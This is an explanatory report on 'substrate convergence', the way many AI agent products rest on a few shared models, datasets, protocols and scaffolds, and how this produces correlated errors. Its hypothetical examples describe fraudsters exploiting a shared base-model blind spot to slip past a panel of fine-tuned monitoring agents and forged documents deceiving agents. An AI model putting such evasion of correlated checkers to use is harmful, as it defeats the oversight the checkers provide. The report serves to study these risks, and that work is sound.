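# Substrate convergence: many AI agents built on the same few foundations

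## What does it mean for AI agents to share a substrate?

An AI agent is software that pursues a task over many steps, using a large language model (a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word) to decide what to do at each one. Companies sell many differently named agents for recruitment, programming, accounting and customer service. Most of them run on a handful of models, which a few developers train on overlapping text for similar purposes. "Substrate convergence" means that many agents that look separate rest on the same or very similar foundations. The term is not established, and most of the research uses "algorithmic monoculture", "homogenization" or "correlated errors" instead. Substrate convergence is unrelated to "substrate-needs convergence", Forrest Landry's theory that selection pressure on self-sustaining machines would eventually make the Earth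 unliveable for humans. Remmelt Ellen sets out that theory in *The convergent dynamic we missed*.

A firm might buy three tools from three vendors, one to screen job applicants, one to write code and one to audit the accounts. The tools have different contracts, interfaces and sales teams, but all three rely on the same model to make decisions. If that model too readily treats documents with official-looking letterheads as genuine, the hiring tool would accept a forged diploma, the auditing tool would pass a forged invoice, and the coding agent would install a harmful package because a forged security notice recommends it. These failures would seem unrelated to the firm because they appear in three departments, but the same flaw in the model would have caused all of them.

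That firm is invented, but real companies use similar tools. Anthropic's *Fountain accelerates frontline workforce hiring and management with Claude* reports that Fountain, which sells hiring software for frontline jobs, screens candidates with Anthropic's model Claude. The recruitment company micro1 uses Claude models to conduct 3,000 technical interviews a day, according to Anthropic's *Customer story*. Anthropic also reports that the accounting firm KPMG has built Claude into Digital Gateway, its main platform for client work. These are a supplier's accounts of its own customers, so although they are good evidence of which models the tools run on, they are weak evidence of how well the tools work.

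### The layers of an agent

An agent is built in stages, and different people control them. The model's developer first pre-trains a network to predict text from a very large collection, which gives it most of its knowledge. The developer then post-trains the model on worked examples, human preferences or rewards for success, which shapes how it answers, what it refuses and how it approaches a task. These two stages produce the model's weights, a fixed set of numbers that the model uses to respond to every customer's request.

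The vendor builds on top of the model, writing instructions that set out the model's job and the rules that apply. It also writes the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists a scaffold's usual parts: code that carries out the actions the model's text calls for, code that feeds the results back, connections to outside tools, some form of memory, and often a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes and plans again. The model also has a context, which is everything it can read at a given moment, including the instructions, the applicant's CV and the record of its own earlier steps.

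| Layer | Who sets it | Across the firm's three tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Model developer | Same |
| Post-training | Model developer, sometimes with additions by the vendor | Same or nearly so |
| Instructions | Vendor and customer | Different |
| Scaffold | Vendor | Different, though vendors may borrow the same frameworks |
| Context | The task, the user and the scaffold | Different, unless the tools read the same documents |

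Companies that build agents on a shared model usually control the context and code around it, but not the model itself. Kepler, which builds AI for financial services, is an example. Anthropic's *How Kepler built verifiable AI for financial services with Claude* reports that Kepler's engineers test every change of prompt, context or model against thousands of cases before release. When a test fails, they can trace the fault to Claude's reasoning, the context they supplied or the code that ran afterwards. They can fix the context and code themselves, but if the fault is in Claude's reasoning, they must work around it or wait for Anthropic's next version, which they benchmark within hours of its release. Kepler has also trained specialised models, but it built some of them on Claude, so even a vendor's "own model" may depend on the common supplier.

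Everything a buyer can see of a product (its name, manner, tools and speciality) belongs to the upper layers. A mistake that starts in the vendor's instructions stays in that vendor's product, while one that starts in the weights can turn up in any product that uses them.

### Degrees of sameness

Agents share a substrate most closely when they are copies of one model. Three tools that call the same version of Claude, for example, differ only in what surrounds the model. They have the same tendencies but won't always give the same answers, because the software picks each word partly at random and because, as Reid and colleagues point out, slightly rewording a request can change the result a good deal.

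A vendor can also fine-tune a base model, which means training it further on the vendor's own material. Reid and colleagues imagine a fraud-detection system with five agents, all fine-tuned from one base model, for monitoring transactions, analysing patterns, scoring risk, checking compliance and raising alerts. Fraudsters find a linguistic pattern that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss it, because fine-tuning gave them different skills without removing the base model's weakness. Because no agent disagrees, the system reports high confidence in the transactions.

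Successive models from one developer have less in common. The new model has new weights, but much of the data, the methods and the staff's idea of a good answer usually carries over. If a firm uses this year's model to check last year's, the check is probably less independent than the firm would expect from the version numbers. If other vendors move to new versions as quickly as Kepler does, a change in one model may also reach many products at about the same time.

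Models from different developers may be less diverse than they look, because they tend to share an architecture (nearly all are transformers), large stretches of training data such as the web archive Common Crawl, and a similar post-training recipe based on human ratings. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore warns that a system built on nominally different models can still be a monoculture. Shared ingredients are a reason to expect similar behaviour, but the degree of similarity has to be measured. Heavy fine-tuning might well make even two copies of the same model differ more, on some tasks, than two rival models did to begin with.

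### Monoculture, in fields and in software

In farming, monoculture means growing a single crop or variety over a large area, and the standard cautionary example is the American corn crop of 1970. Companies produce hybrid seed by crossing two inbred lines, and they have to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels. Breeders then found a cheaper way, a variant of the cytoplasm (the part of a cell outside the nucleus, inherited from the mother plant) that made the plants male-sterile. By 1970 more than 85% of the hybrids in American fields carried this "Texas" cytoplasm, according to *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*. A new race of a fungus was especially destructive to those plants, and by the same account it destroyed 15% of the crop. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the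 loss at about 16% and adds that the epidemic lasted only one year.

Shike's *When the Corn Died* reprints a statement from the spring of 1970 in which Art Hooker, a scientist at the University of Illinois, said that American corn hybrids came from many different inbred lines and varied genetically, but that their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform". A farmer could choose a different hybrid from the neighbours and still plant corn with the same weakness. This closely resembles the case of three vendors whose agents all run on one model.

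According to the National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, a crop's vulnerability to a hazard depends on whether its plants are uniform in the trait that governs susceptibility to that hazard, and on how much land they cover, not on uniformity alone. Plants that differ in nearly everything else can still share that trait, as American chestnuts did when a fungus almost wiped them out, though such cases are unusual. Likewise, no single similarity score can show whether AI agents share a vulnerability. Two models may write in different styles and misread the same chart, or sound alike and fail on different things.

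The argument reached computing in earnest in the early 2000s. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) blamed the dominance of Microsoft's products for much of the internet's insecurity. Geer lost his job at the consultancy @Stake after co-writing the report, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), the usual starting point for work on algorithms, uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, such as employers screening applicants or lenders screening borrowers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defines it more strictly, as a single algorithm making all the decisions of a certain type, and calls the opposite polyculture. The strict definition would exclude most of what matters for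 agents, which usually share some components without being identical. A wider usage goes back to work by Bommasani and others in 2022 on what *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls the "component sharing hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, when different organisations build on the same foundation model, or on models trained on the same data, their systems will more often reject the same people. This report uses "monoculture" in the wider sense, which includes algorithms that share components.

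Hedden and Raghavan also warn against concluding from a quick comparison with farming that algorithmic monoculture is bad. They are right to do so. One difference is that the blight fungus had to travel from field to field, while a flaw in a model's weights is already present in every product that uses them.

### Common cause and spread

In common cause, agents act alike because they share a feature, even with no contact between them. In spread, one agent's behaviour changes another's through messages, shared files or example. The fraud system above is a case of common cause, since each of the five agents would have missed the scheme alone. Reid and colleagues give an example of spread in which a panel of agents at a consulting firm has to plan a product launch. One agent argues early for an aggressive social-media campaign, and the others come to agree, though trade shows and business partnerships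 would have suited the market better. Most of the agents would not have reached that conclusion separately.

An experimenter can often distinguish errors with a common cause from errors that spread between agents by running the agents in isolation on the same cases. Errors that still coincide have a common cause, while those that coincide only when the agents can read each other's output suggest spread. The shared layer that causes the errors can be the context rather than the model. For example, three agents that all consult one mistaken document will make the same error even if three different developers built their models.

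The two problems need different remedies. Cutting the channels between agents stops spread but does not remove a shared blind spot. Swapping in a different model may remove the blind spot, but the new model may defer to other agents just as readily. In practice, the two problems also reinforce each other. Reid and colleagues cite work by Estornell and Liu (2024) in which debates between similar models settled on the initial majority view. If common training data has given most of the agents the same misconception, the debate starts with a wrong majority and then entrenches its view. An observer who sees only the final vote can't tell how much each process contributed.

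*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the similarity that agents show by default from the similarity they adopt because a situation rewards it. In the paper's coordination games, language models began with very similar choices and, like human players, adjusted how similar they were as the payoffs changed. They were excellent at matching one another, but did worse than people at choosing differently when the payoffs rewarded it. At least in these simple games, rewarding difference did not fully remove the models' default similarity.

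### The arithmetic of a second checker

A common cause of errors is most clearly harmful when one agent is supposed to catch what another misses. Suppose two agents check the same invoices and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time (10% of 10%). If the two agents always respond identically, the second misses exactly what the first missed, so the joint figure is 10% and the second agent adds cost without catching any more faults.

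Real pairs fall somewhere between. Let p be the share of faults that each checker misses, and score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each checker's score then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of the two scores is the share of faults that both miss, minus p². The error correlation r is that covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging gives

share that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p).

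With p at 10% the formula gives the following.

| Error correlation r | Both checkers miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint failures. The relative increase is larger when the checkers are more accurate. If each misses only 1% of faults, independence would leave one fault in 10,000 undetected, while a correlation of 0.5 would leave about 50. A firm that multiplies two small error rates together to show that its process is safe will therefore underestimate joint failures by the largest factor when its agents are individually most accurate.

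Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. How much less depends on how the errors arise, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often three or more fail together. In a simple model, suppose each checker misses 10% of faults, and that the checkers behave as one on half of all faults and independently on the other half. Any two of them then have a correlation of 0.5. Three checkers jointly miss 5.05% of faults and ten still miss 5%, because adding checkers doesn't help with the faults on which they behave as one. Gradient Institute adds that such failures are hard to see from outside, since ten agents that agree because they are right look the same as ten that agree because they share a flaw.

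A positive r does not prove a shared substrate, however, because some faults are harder to catch than others. Suppose half the faults are so easy that nobody misses them, and two unrelated checkers each miss 20% of the rest. Each misses 10% overall, as before, but both miss 2% instead of 1%, so r is about 0.11 solely because some faults are harder. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that "too much" agreement always means more than some baseline predicts, and that the researcher has to choose the baseline, along with the set of models and questions. The choice hardly matters to the firm with the invoices, since the faults get through whatever the reason, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to attribute the shared misses to a shared model, because if the baseline ignores difficulty, agreement caused by hard questions will be mistaken for evidence of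 sameness.

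## What do today's AI agents share?

A researcher has to know what agents have in common before attributing their shared mistakes to a shared substrate, but companies keep much of that information secret. How much outsiders know depends on the layer. Anyone can read the code of an open-source scaffold, and model developers often name their customers, but the companies behind the leading models disclose little about their training data and even less about whom they pay to help produce it.

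### Models and their suppliers

There seems to be no public count of deployed agents by underlying model. The nearest figure dates from 2024, when the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 British financial firms about AI. The top three model suppliers reportedly accounted for 44% of the firms' mentions of suppliers. This figure is a poor guide to agents in 2026 because it covers one industry in one country, at a time when few firms ran agents, and includes all kinds of AI, not only language models. It also doesn't measure how much the firms used each supplier's models.

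More recent evidence is qualitative. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, draws on conversations in mid-2026 with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. Most of the agents these businesses described were of two kinds. Some help staff with programming, research or scheduling, and a person or a program can check their output. Others deal with customers or incoming documents under strict limits.

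The ways firms get these agents favour large suppliers. According to Reid and colleagues, the big office-software suites matter disproportionately because their makers build agents into everyday tools, which puts them in front of non-technical staff by default. Other firms buy agents through Microsoft Copilot Studio, Amazon Bedrock Agents or OpenAI Presence, or from specialists who tailor a customer-service agent to each client. Buyers need no technical expertise and may well never ask which model an agent uses. Counting a firm's suppliers is also a poor way to estimate how many models it relies on. Amazon's Bedrock offers models from several developers, so two agents from one platform may run on different models, while two from rival platforms may run on the same one. Reid and colleagues describe how a few models could reach many firms, but they give no market shares and don't show how many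 firms those models have reached.

They also found that firms rarely connect their agents to one another on purpose. A firm may have several, but the agents mostly meet by accident, through shared documents, calendars or code. The main exception is in programming, where commercial products start extra worker agents to handle parts of a task. If that picture is typical, similar behaviour among a firm's agents is at present more likely to have a common cause than to have spread between them. (The Australian report also uses the word "substrate", but for the medium that links agents, such as a network or a file system.)

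In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group examined what firms gain by using several suppliers. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announces a study with the insurer, *The AI Resilience Challenge*, about how seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so that failures could spread across whole industries. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes the study's two mechanisms. Concentration risk comes from dependence on the same suppliers, so that one outage stops many businesses at once. Correlation risk arises when different systems keep running but make similar bad decisions because they rely on comparable training data, assumptions or decision logic.

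An outage is obvious to everyone it affects, but correlated bad decisions may never produce a single event that reveals the connection. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) explains that the pattern may emerge only gradually, from insurance claims, complaints, regulators' interventions and lawsuits at otherwise unrelated organisations. This matters to insurers because they spread risk by covering businesses in different markets, which works only to the extent that those businesses' losses are independent. A weakness shared by the businesses' AI systems could bring in claims from all of those markets together.

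The study gives weaker support to the claim that such weaknesses are common. It rests on 50 interviews from July to September 2026. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports that Zurich commissioned the study and that 36 of the 50 interviewees were Zurich executives. Business Quarter notes that the researchers did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The interviews show what worries people who insure and manage these risks. The claim that systems from different suppliers usually rest on similar data and architectures needs technical evidence, which is patchy.

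### Pre-training data

Companies disclosed more about their training data a few years ago, when papers from OpenAI and Meta showed that both drew most of their text from the web archive Common Crawl. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 put filtered text from Common Crawl at 60% of the training mixture, with the rest from pages that Reddit users had linked to, books and Wikipedia. Meta's 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model listed 67% from Common Crawl and another 15% from C4, a cleaned-up extract of the same archive. The remainder came from public code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

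Such lists then became rare. In 2023, OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's training data in any detail, citing competition and safety, and the leading developers now tend to disclose broad categories at most. Heavy overlap in the training data of the models that run agents in 2026 is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. A developer who needs trillions of words has few places to find them, and leaving out Wikipedia or the main public code collections would mean giving up some of the best material available.

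Two models trained on Common Crawl could share most of their training data or a good deal less. Common Crawl is too large and messy to use whole, so each developer filters it, and two filters can keep quite different pages. Developers also decide how many times to train on each source, and some pay for text that their rivals can't get.

Newer collections also contain text that models wrote, some of which developers add deliberately. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3, a family of openly available models, describes using earlier Qwen models to produce trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of extra training text. This ties Alibaba's new models more closely to its old ones. A company's crawler can also collect a rival's chatbot output unplanned, after people publish it on the web. It is not publicly known how much of this text gets past developers' filters, and people can't reliably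 recognise model-written text once someone has edited it.

### Post-training: objectives, distillation and data firms

Developers also train for similar things. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to training by the companies that make the models, with techniques such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method works best for software, where a test can show within seconds whether code works, and much less well for law, where a qualified lawyer has to judge the answer. Developers who depend on automatic checks will therefore tend to train hardest on the same kinds of task and give less attention to the same others. The general method is public, but most of the tasks and exact rewards are not.

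Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, creates a more direct link. Much of it is done openly and is uncontroversial. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alibaba describes distilling its small Qwen3 models from its own larger ones, and that the team behind Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, used stronger models to generate training data. It adds that stronger models generated much of the public data for post-training. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples from its own models. A customer who chose one built on Qwen and another built on Llama for variety would still have two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's models.

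Distillation without permission is harder to establish. Large developers generally forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competitor. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing so anyway. The accusers have a commercial interest in the charge, and although they can count suspicious requests to their own systems, they can't see what a rival did with the answers. Their statements make it likely that some supposedly separate models are related, but not how closely. (How a student model picks up its teacher's traits, including some that the examples don't visibly contain, is a matter for the next section.)

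Zhou and colleagues' own experiment shows clearly how a single distilled dataset ends up in several models. Their system, Athanor, lets AI agents carry out post-training research on real hardware. Four agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, worked for 104 hours on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pre-trained. Each agent had eight processors, a pool of public datasets and some starter code. Their goal, given in one sentence, was to raise the model's score on tests of mathematics, logic, programming, knowledge, following instructions and acting over several steps. They got no research advice and could not call a stronger model for help.

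The agents raised the model's average score from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the version that Alibaba post-trained. The two versions also scored about the same on a second set of tests that the agents did not know about. The whole campaign cost about $12,000.

Within the first hour, each agent had put together its own training mixture of roughly 300,000 to 600,000 examples. The largest source in all four mixtures was AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of worked reasoning, which supplied 76% to 87% of the examples from public datasets. These percentages exclude material that the agents generated themselves. Two agents may also have taken different examples from the collection, and so trained on different solutions written in the same way.

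Zhou and colleagues suggest that all four agents settled on the same collection because they are copies of one model and so start with the same expectations about what will work. That fits the speed of the choice, but the set-up leaves other explanations open. The agents could read one another's notes and results from the start, so one may have followed another. They also chose from the same pool of data. The collection may have been the best available, and a group of human researchers might have picked it too. Alternatives that the agents tried later did score lower, and they dropped two of these after a single round of experiments, but they never compared two data sources with everything else held equal. Running the agents in isolation, with some on another developer's model, would help to separate these explanations.

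The agents did little to guard against a fault in the collection. They read sample rows and caught problems of format, length and difficulty, but they rarely checked whether the answers were right, and a filter they planned for suspicious answers never ran. Any systematic error in the solutions would have gone into all four models. The agents also copied saved versions of the models from one another 57 times and averaged several of them, so the final models were partly derived from one another as well as trained on the same data.

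The experiment is a single campaign with one kind of agent, and it can't show how companies choose their data. But it suggests that convergence could reinforce itself. If several companies let the same model run their post-training, their products could become more alike, even if the companies start from different base models.

The last source of common post-training data is the firms that sell it. Developers buy human-written answers and ratings, and training environments, which are simulated workplaces or programming tasks where a model can practise and earn rewards. Some sellers have served several laboratories at once. Scale AI, a large supplier of human-labelled data, worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta until June 2025, when Meta agreed to buy 49% of it and Reuters reported that Google, its biggest customer, planned to leave. Google's reaction suggests that such firms see a good deal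 of what their customers are working on, but it doesn't show that the customers received the same data. A firm may write separate tasks for each laboratory and still use the same workers, instructions and notion of a good answer. Because the contracts are confidential, outsiders can't tell how often this happens, and the evidence for this layer is weaker than for any other.

### Protocols and scaffolds

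Agents also share the protocols that connect them to tools and to each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 and other developers later adopted, sets a common way for models to call tools. Agent2Agent (A2A) does the same for messages between agents. A company that writes one MCP connector for its database can offer it to any agent that supports the protocol. But a connector that returns wrong data or describes its tool misleadingly can give the same bad input to models from many developers.

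The software around the model also seems to be growing more alike. Dai (2026), in *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, read the source code of three open scaffolds for programming agents, which he chose because their makers disagreed about how to build one. LangChain's Deep Agents came with planning, memory and helper agents built in. Two independent engineers designed Pi to be the smallest useful scaffold, with four tools and a very short prompt. In DeepSeek's DSH, everything is a plug-in, including the loop that runs the agent. Dai fixed the points of comparison before reading the code closely. He developed his account from Deep Agents and Pi, then checked it against DSH.

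He found the same five elements in all three:

- The basic loop of calling the model and running its tools is small, or the scaffold hands it to another library, and none of the makers tries to compete on it.
- The scaffold adds each step to a running record that it can replay later, although Deep Agents does so only in part.
- Differences between models sit in data files, so that the main code can stay the same whichever model is in use.
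- The agent gets information when it needs it instead of all at once.
- There are clear places where other programmers can attach their own code.

Deep Agents and Pi moved toward this design from opposite directions. Deep Agents dropped its own prompt for the model and no longer includes planning by default. Pi kept its loop small but added an elaborate system beneath it for saving an agent's work and recovering from crashes.

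Dai notes that the three teams did not converge independently. They knew of one another's work, and DSH uses Pi's published package to connect to different models. He attributes the convergence to a mixture of separate discovery, borrowed ideas and reused code. Teams that discover the same good design separately may still write different bugs, while a mistake in a reused package can reach every scaffold that depends on it. Dai also gives examples, though not a count, of similar defects where the same parts connect in scaffolds with opposing designs. This suggests that a common architecture may bring common weak points even without common code.

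The five shared elements are basic infrastructure, so their significance is limited. A replayable record, for example, does not determine whether an agent trusts a forged invoice. The scaffolds also differ in ways that affect how much harm an error can do. DSH confines the agent with the operating system's own protections, Deep Agents does so partly, and Pi leaves confinement to the user. Dai did not read the code of Claude Code or Codex, two of the best-known programming agents, and he read DSH less thoroughly than Deep Agents or Pi.

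The decision by Deep Agents' makers to cut instructions may matter more than the design they arrived at. Zhou and colleagues made a similar change to Athanor after finding that earlier versions, which prescribed how to do research, hindered stronger agents more than they helped. If builders in general write fewer instructions as models improve, the model will determine more of what an agent does, and products built on the same model will differ less. However, Dai cites work in which changing only the scaffold moved scores on a standard programming benchmark by up to fifteen percentage points. The outer layers can evidently still change how well an agent performs, though we can't tell from a higher score whether the remaining failures fall on different tasks.

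The ratings below are judgements about the public evidence, not measurements.

| Layer | What agents have in common | Degree of sharing | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The same weights under different product names | Complete for products on the same version; share of the whole market unknown | Strong for named products, weak for the market |
| Pre-training data | Common Crawl, Wikipedia, books, public code | Probably high, with different filters | Good for some models up to 2023, mostly inference for the leading models since |
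| Training objectives | Human ratings and rewards that a program can check | High in method, unknown in detail | Moderate |
| Fine-tuning data | Public collections that stronger models wrote | Substantial among open models, unknown among closed ones | Good for open models; largely accusations for closed ones |
| Data and environment firms | Workers, instructions and possibly tasks | Some overlap of suppliers; overlap of data unknown | Weak |
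| Tool and message protocols | MCP and A2A | Probably high | Strong on how the protocols work, weaker on how many agents use them |
| Scaffolds | Five design elements and some reused code | High across three open scaffolds | Moderate for those three, weak beyond them |

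## How does shared training become shared behaviour?

Researchers have described three ways similar training can make models behave alike. Models that learn to predict similar text make similar predictions. Training on preferences pushes different models towards the same favoured answers. And a model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that a reader wouldn't find in that output.

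### Learning to predict the same text

In pre-training, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in the data a certain phrase ends in "bank" 70% of the time and in "shore" 30% of the time. The average loss is lowest for a model that predicts exactly 70% and 30%. More generally, if p is the distribution in the data and q is the model's prediction,

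average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the data and is zero only when they match. Two models trained on the same text therefore have the same target whatever their architecture, and if both get close enough to it, they must also be close to each other.

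Agents often meet inputs unlike anything in their models' training data. The mathematics does not determine how models will respond to these inputs, because the loss is computed only on the training data. Two networks could fit that data through different internal computations and then respond differently to a new input.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that models' internal representations converge as well. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Text and images are like shadows of one world, and the hypothesis is that models trained on either are moving towards the same statistical model of that world. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. Fewer solutions work for a model that has to do many tasks. A larger model is more likely to be able to find the best solution. Deep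 networks also tend towards simple solutions, which keeps large networks from settling on needlessly complex ones.

Testing this requires comparing the insides of two networks. A network represents a word or picture as a long list of numbers, and the seventeenth number in one network doesn't correspond to the seventeenth in another. Researchers therefore compare how items relate to one another within each network. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of feeding a list of animals to two models and checking whether "dog" is closer to "cat" or to "wolf" in each. For their main measure, Huh and colleagues find the k nearest neighbours of every item in both models and average the share that the two lists have in common. If the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are wolf, cat and fox in one model and wolf, cat and horse in the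 other, "dog" scores two thirds.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data, and found that the models that did well on more tasks resembled one another more closely. They then gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, though the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers leave open whether this score reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with most of the difference unexplained. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who advised three of the four researchers, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the captions and pictures in this test contained much the same information by design, while most of what people see does not translate easily into words.

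Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raised a more technical objection in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showing that bigger models can look more alike by chance. Many similarity measures use the covariance between two representations. If the representations are independent, with d₁ and d₂ standardised dimensions and n test items, the squared covariances are expected to sum to d₁d₂/(n − 1), so wider models score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Depth has a similar effect, because researchers rarely know which layers to compare and so often try every pair and report the highest score. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, and the highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 100. Width affects nearest-neighbour scores much less, because their chance level for k neighbours is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for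 ten neighbours among a thousand items.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items so that they no longer corresponded, then repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures of overall shape. The same items were still neighbours in different models, but the distances between them differed.

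In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once, because the local measure used only which items were related, while the global ones also used exact distances. They built a global measure without distances by linking all the items into the shortest possible network (a minimum spanning tree) and counting the links that two models had in common. With the same correction for chance, agreement on these links also rose with model size. When they required the distances to match as well, agreement weakened at both scales, and the trend flattened as the requirement became stricter.

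Together, these results support a limited kind of convergence, in which capable models increasingly agree on which things are similar. This agreement is probably what matters most for agents. If a model groups a forged invoice with genuine ones, an agent may well pay it, whatever the exact distances between them in the model's representation. But none of these tests included a decision, and many compared vision models with language models rather than comparing the language models that compete to run agents. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that measured similarity depends on the test data as well as on the models. Some evidence also comes from materials science, where Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven independently developed models of how atoms interact organise atomic environments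 in remarkably similar ways.

Whether convergence is harmful depends partly on what the models converge on. If they are approaching an accurate picture of the world, larger models should make fewer errors, and Huh and colleagues predict that they will hallucinate less if the training data are rich enough. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures don't show that models represent reality, because the models may have learned the same spurious correlation. That would be worrying for a firm that relies on several models, since they would all make the same mistake.

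### Preference training narrows the answers

Pre-trained models imitate a wide range of writers, including bad ones. Post-training then rewards some answers more than others, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without that penalty a model may drift into odd text that happens to score well. Write π for the trained model, π_ref for the model before this stage and r(y) for the reward of answer y. Training then tries to maximise

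average reward − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, derives from this objective, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

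π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

For example, two models might choose between answers A and B. One chooses A with a probability of 0.6 and the other with a probability of 0.4, so they agree with a probability of 0.48 (0.6 × 0.4 for A, plus 0.4 × 0.6 for B). Both are then trained with a reward that is higher by 1 for A. If β is 0.5, this training multiplies each model's odds of choosing A over B by e², or about 7.4. The first model's odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1 and the second's from 0.67 to 4.9, so their probabilities of choosing A rise to about 0.92 and 0.83.

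| Penalty β | First model chooses A | Second model chooses A | The two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The first model's odds are still 2.25 times the second's, but the difference rarely shows because both now nearly always choose A. The calculation doesn't require A to be correct, so if raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the two models will converge on the wrong one. If A and B earn equal reward, the odds don't change and agreement stays at 0.48. The formula therefore predicts convergence only on questions where the raters or automatic checks reward one answer more than the other.

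Real training stops short of this optimum, and no two developers use exactly the same reward, so the formula is a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The best-known measurement of the narrowing is in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024), which uses "generative monoculture" to mean that a model's output is less varied than the human writing available for its training. The term describes a loss of variety within one model, but models that each narrow towards the same popular answers will also become more alike.

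Wu and colleagues chose 742 books from Goodreads, with ten reviews each, and had several models write up to ten reviews of every book. They used a classifier to label all the reviews as positive or negative, then counted the books whose average score was above 0.95, meaning that nearly all the reviews were favourable.

| Source of the reviews | Books with almost only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
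| Llama-2, pre-trained only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama-2 fine-tuned on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, tuned with human preferences | 82.1% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 100%. The pre-trained model stayed close to the human reviews, so post-training is the likely cause. Wu and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces variety most, but the two tuned versions of Llama-2 also learned from different examples, so the comparison can't show whether the training method or the examples made the difference. They also could not confirm that the Goodreads reviews were in the training data. These models are old, and the percentages are not estimates for the models that run agents in 2026.

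Attempts to restore the variety mostly failed. Wu and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, and let the models draw on a wider range of words. At the most random settings, only about half of Llama-2-chat's reviews were still coherent. Asking it to write as a particular person helped more, cutting the share from 82.1% to 58.1%.

The two-answer example helps to explain why randomness is a poor remedy. Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds. To bring the first model back from 0.92 to 0.6, one would need a temperature of about 6, and Llama-2-chat was already breaking down at 1.5. The second model originally preferred B, and no temperature can restore that preference, because temperature flattens the odds without reversing them. (Real systems apply temperature to each token and not to whole answers, so this is only an analogy.)

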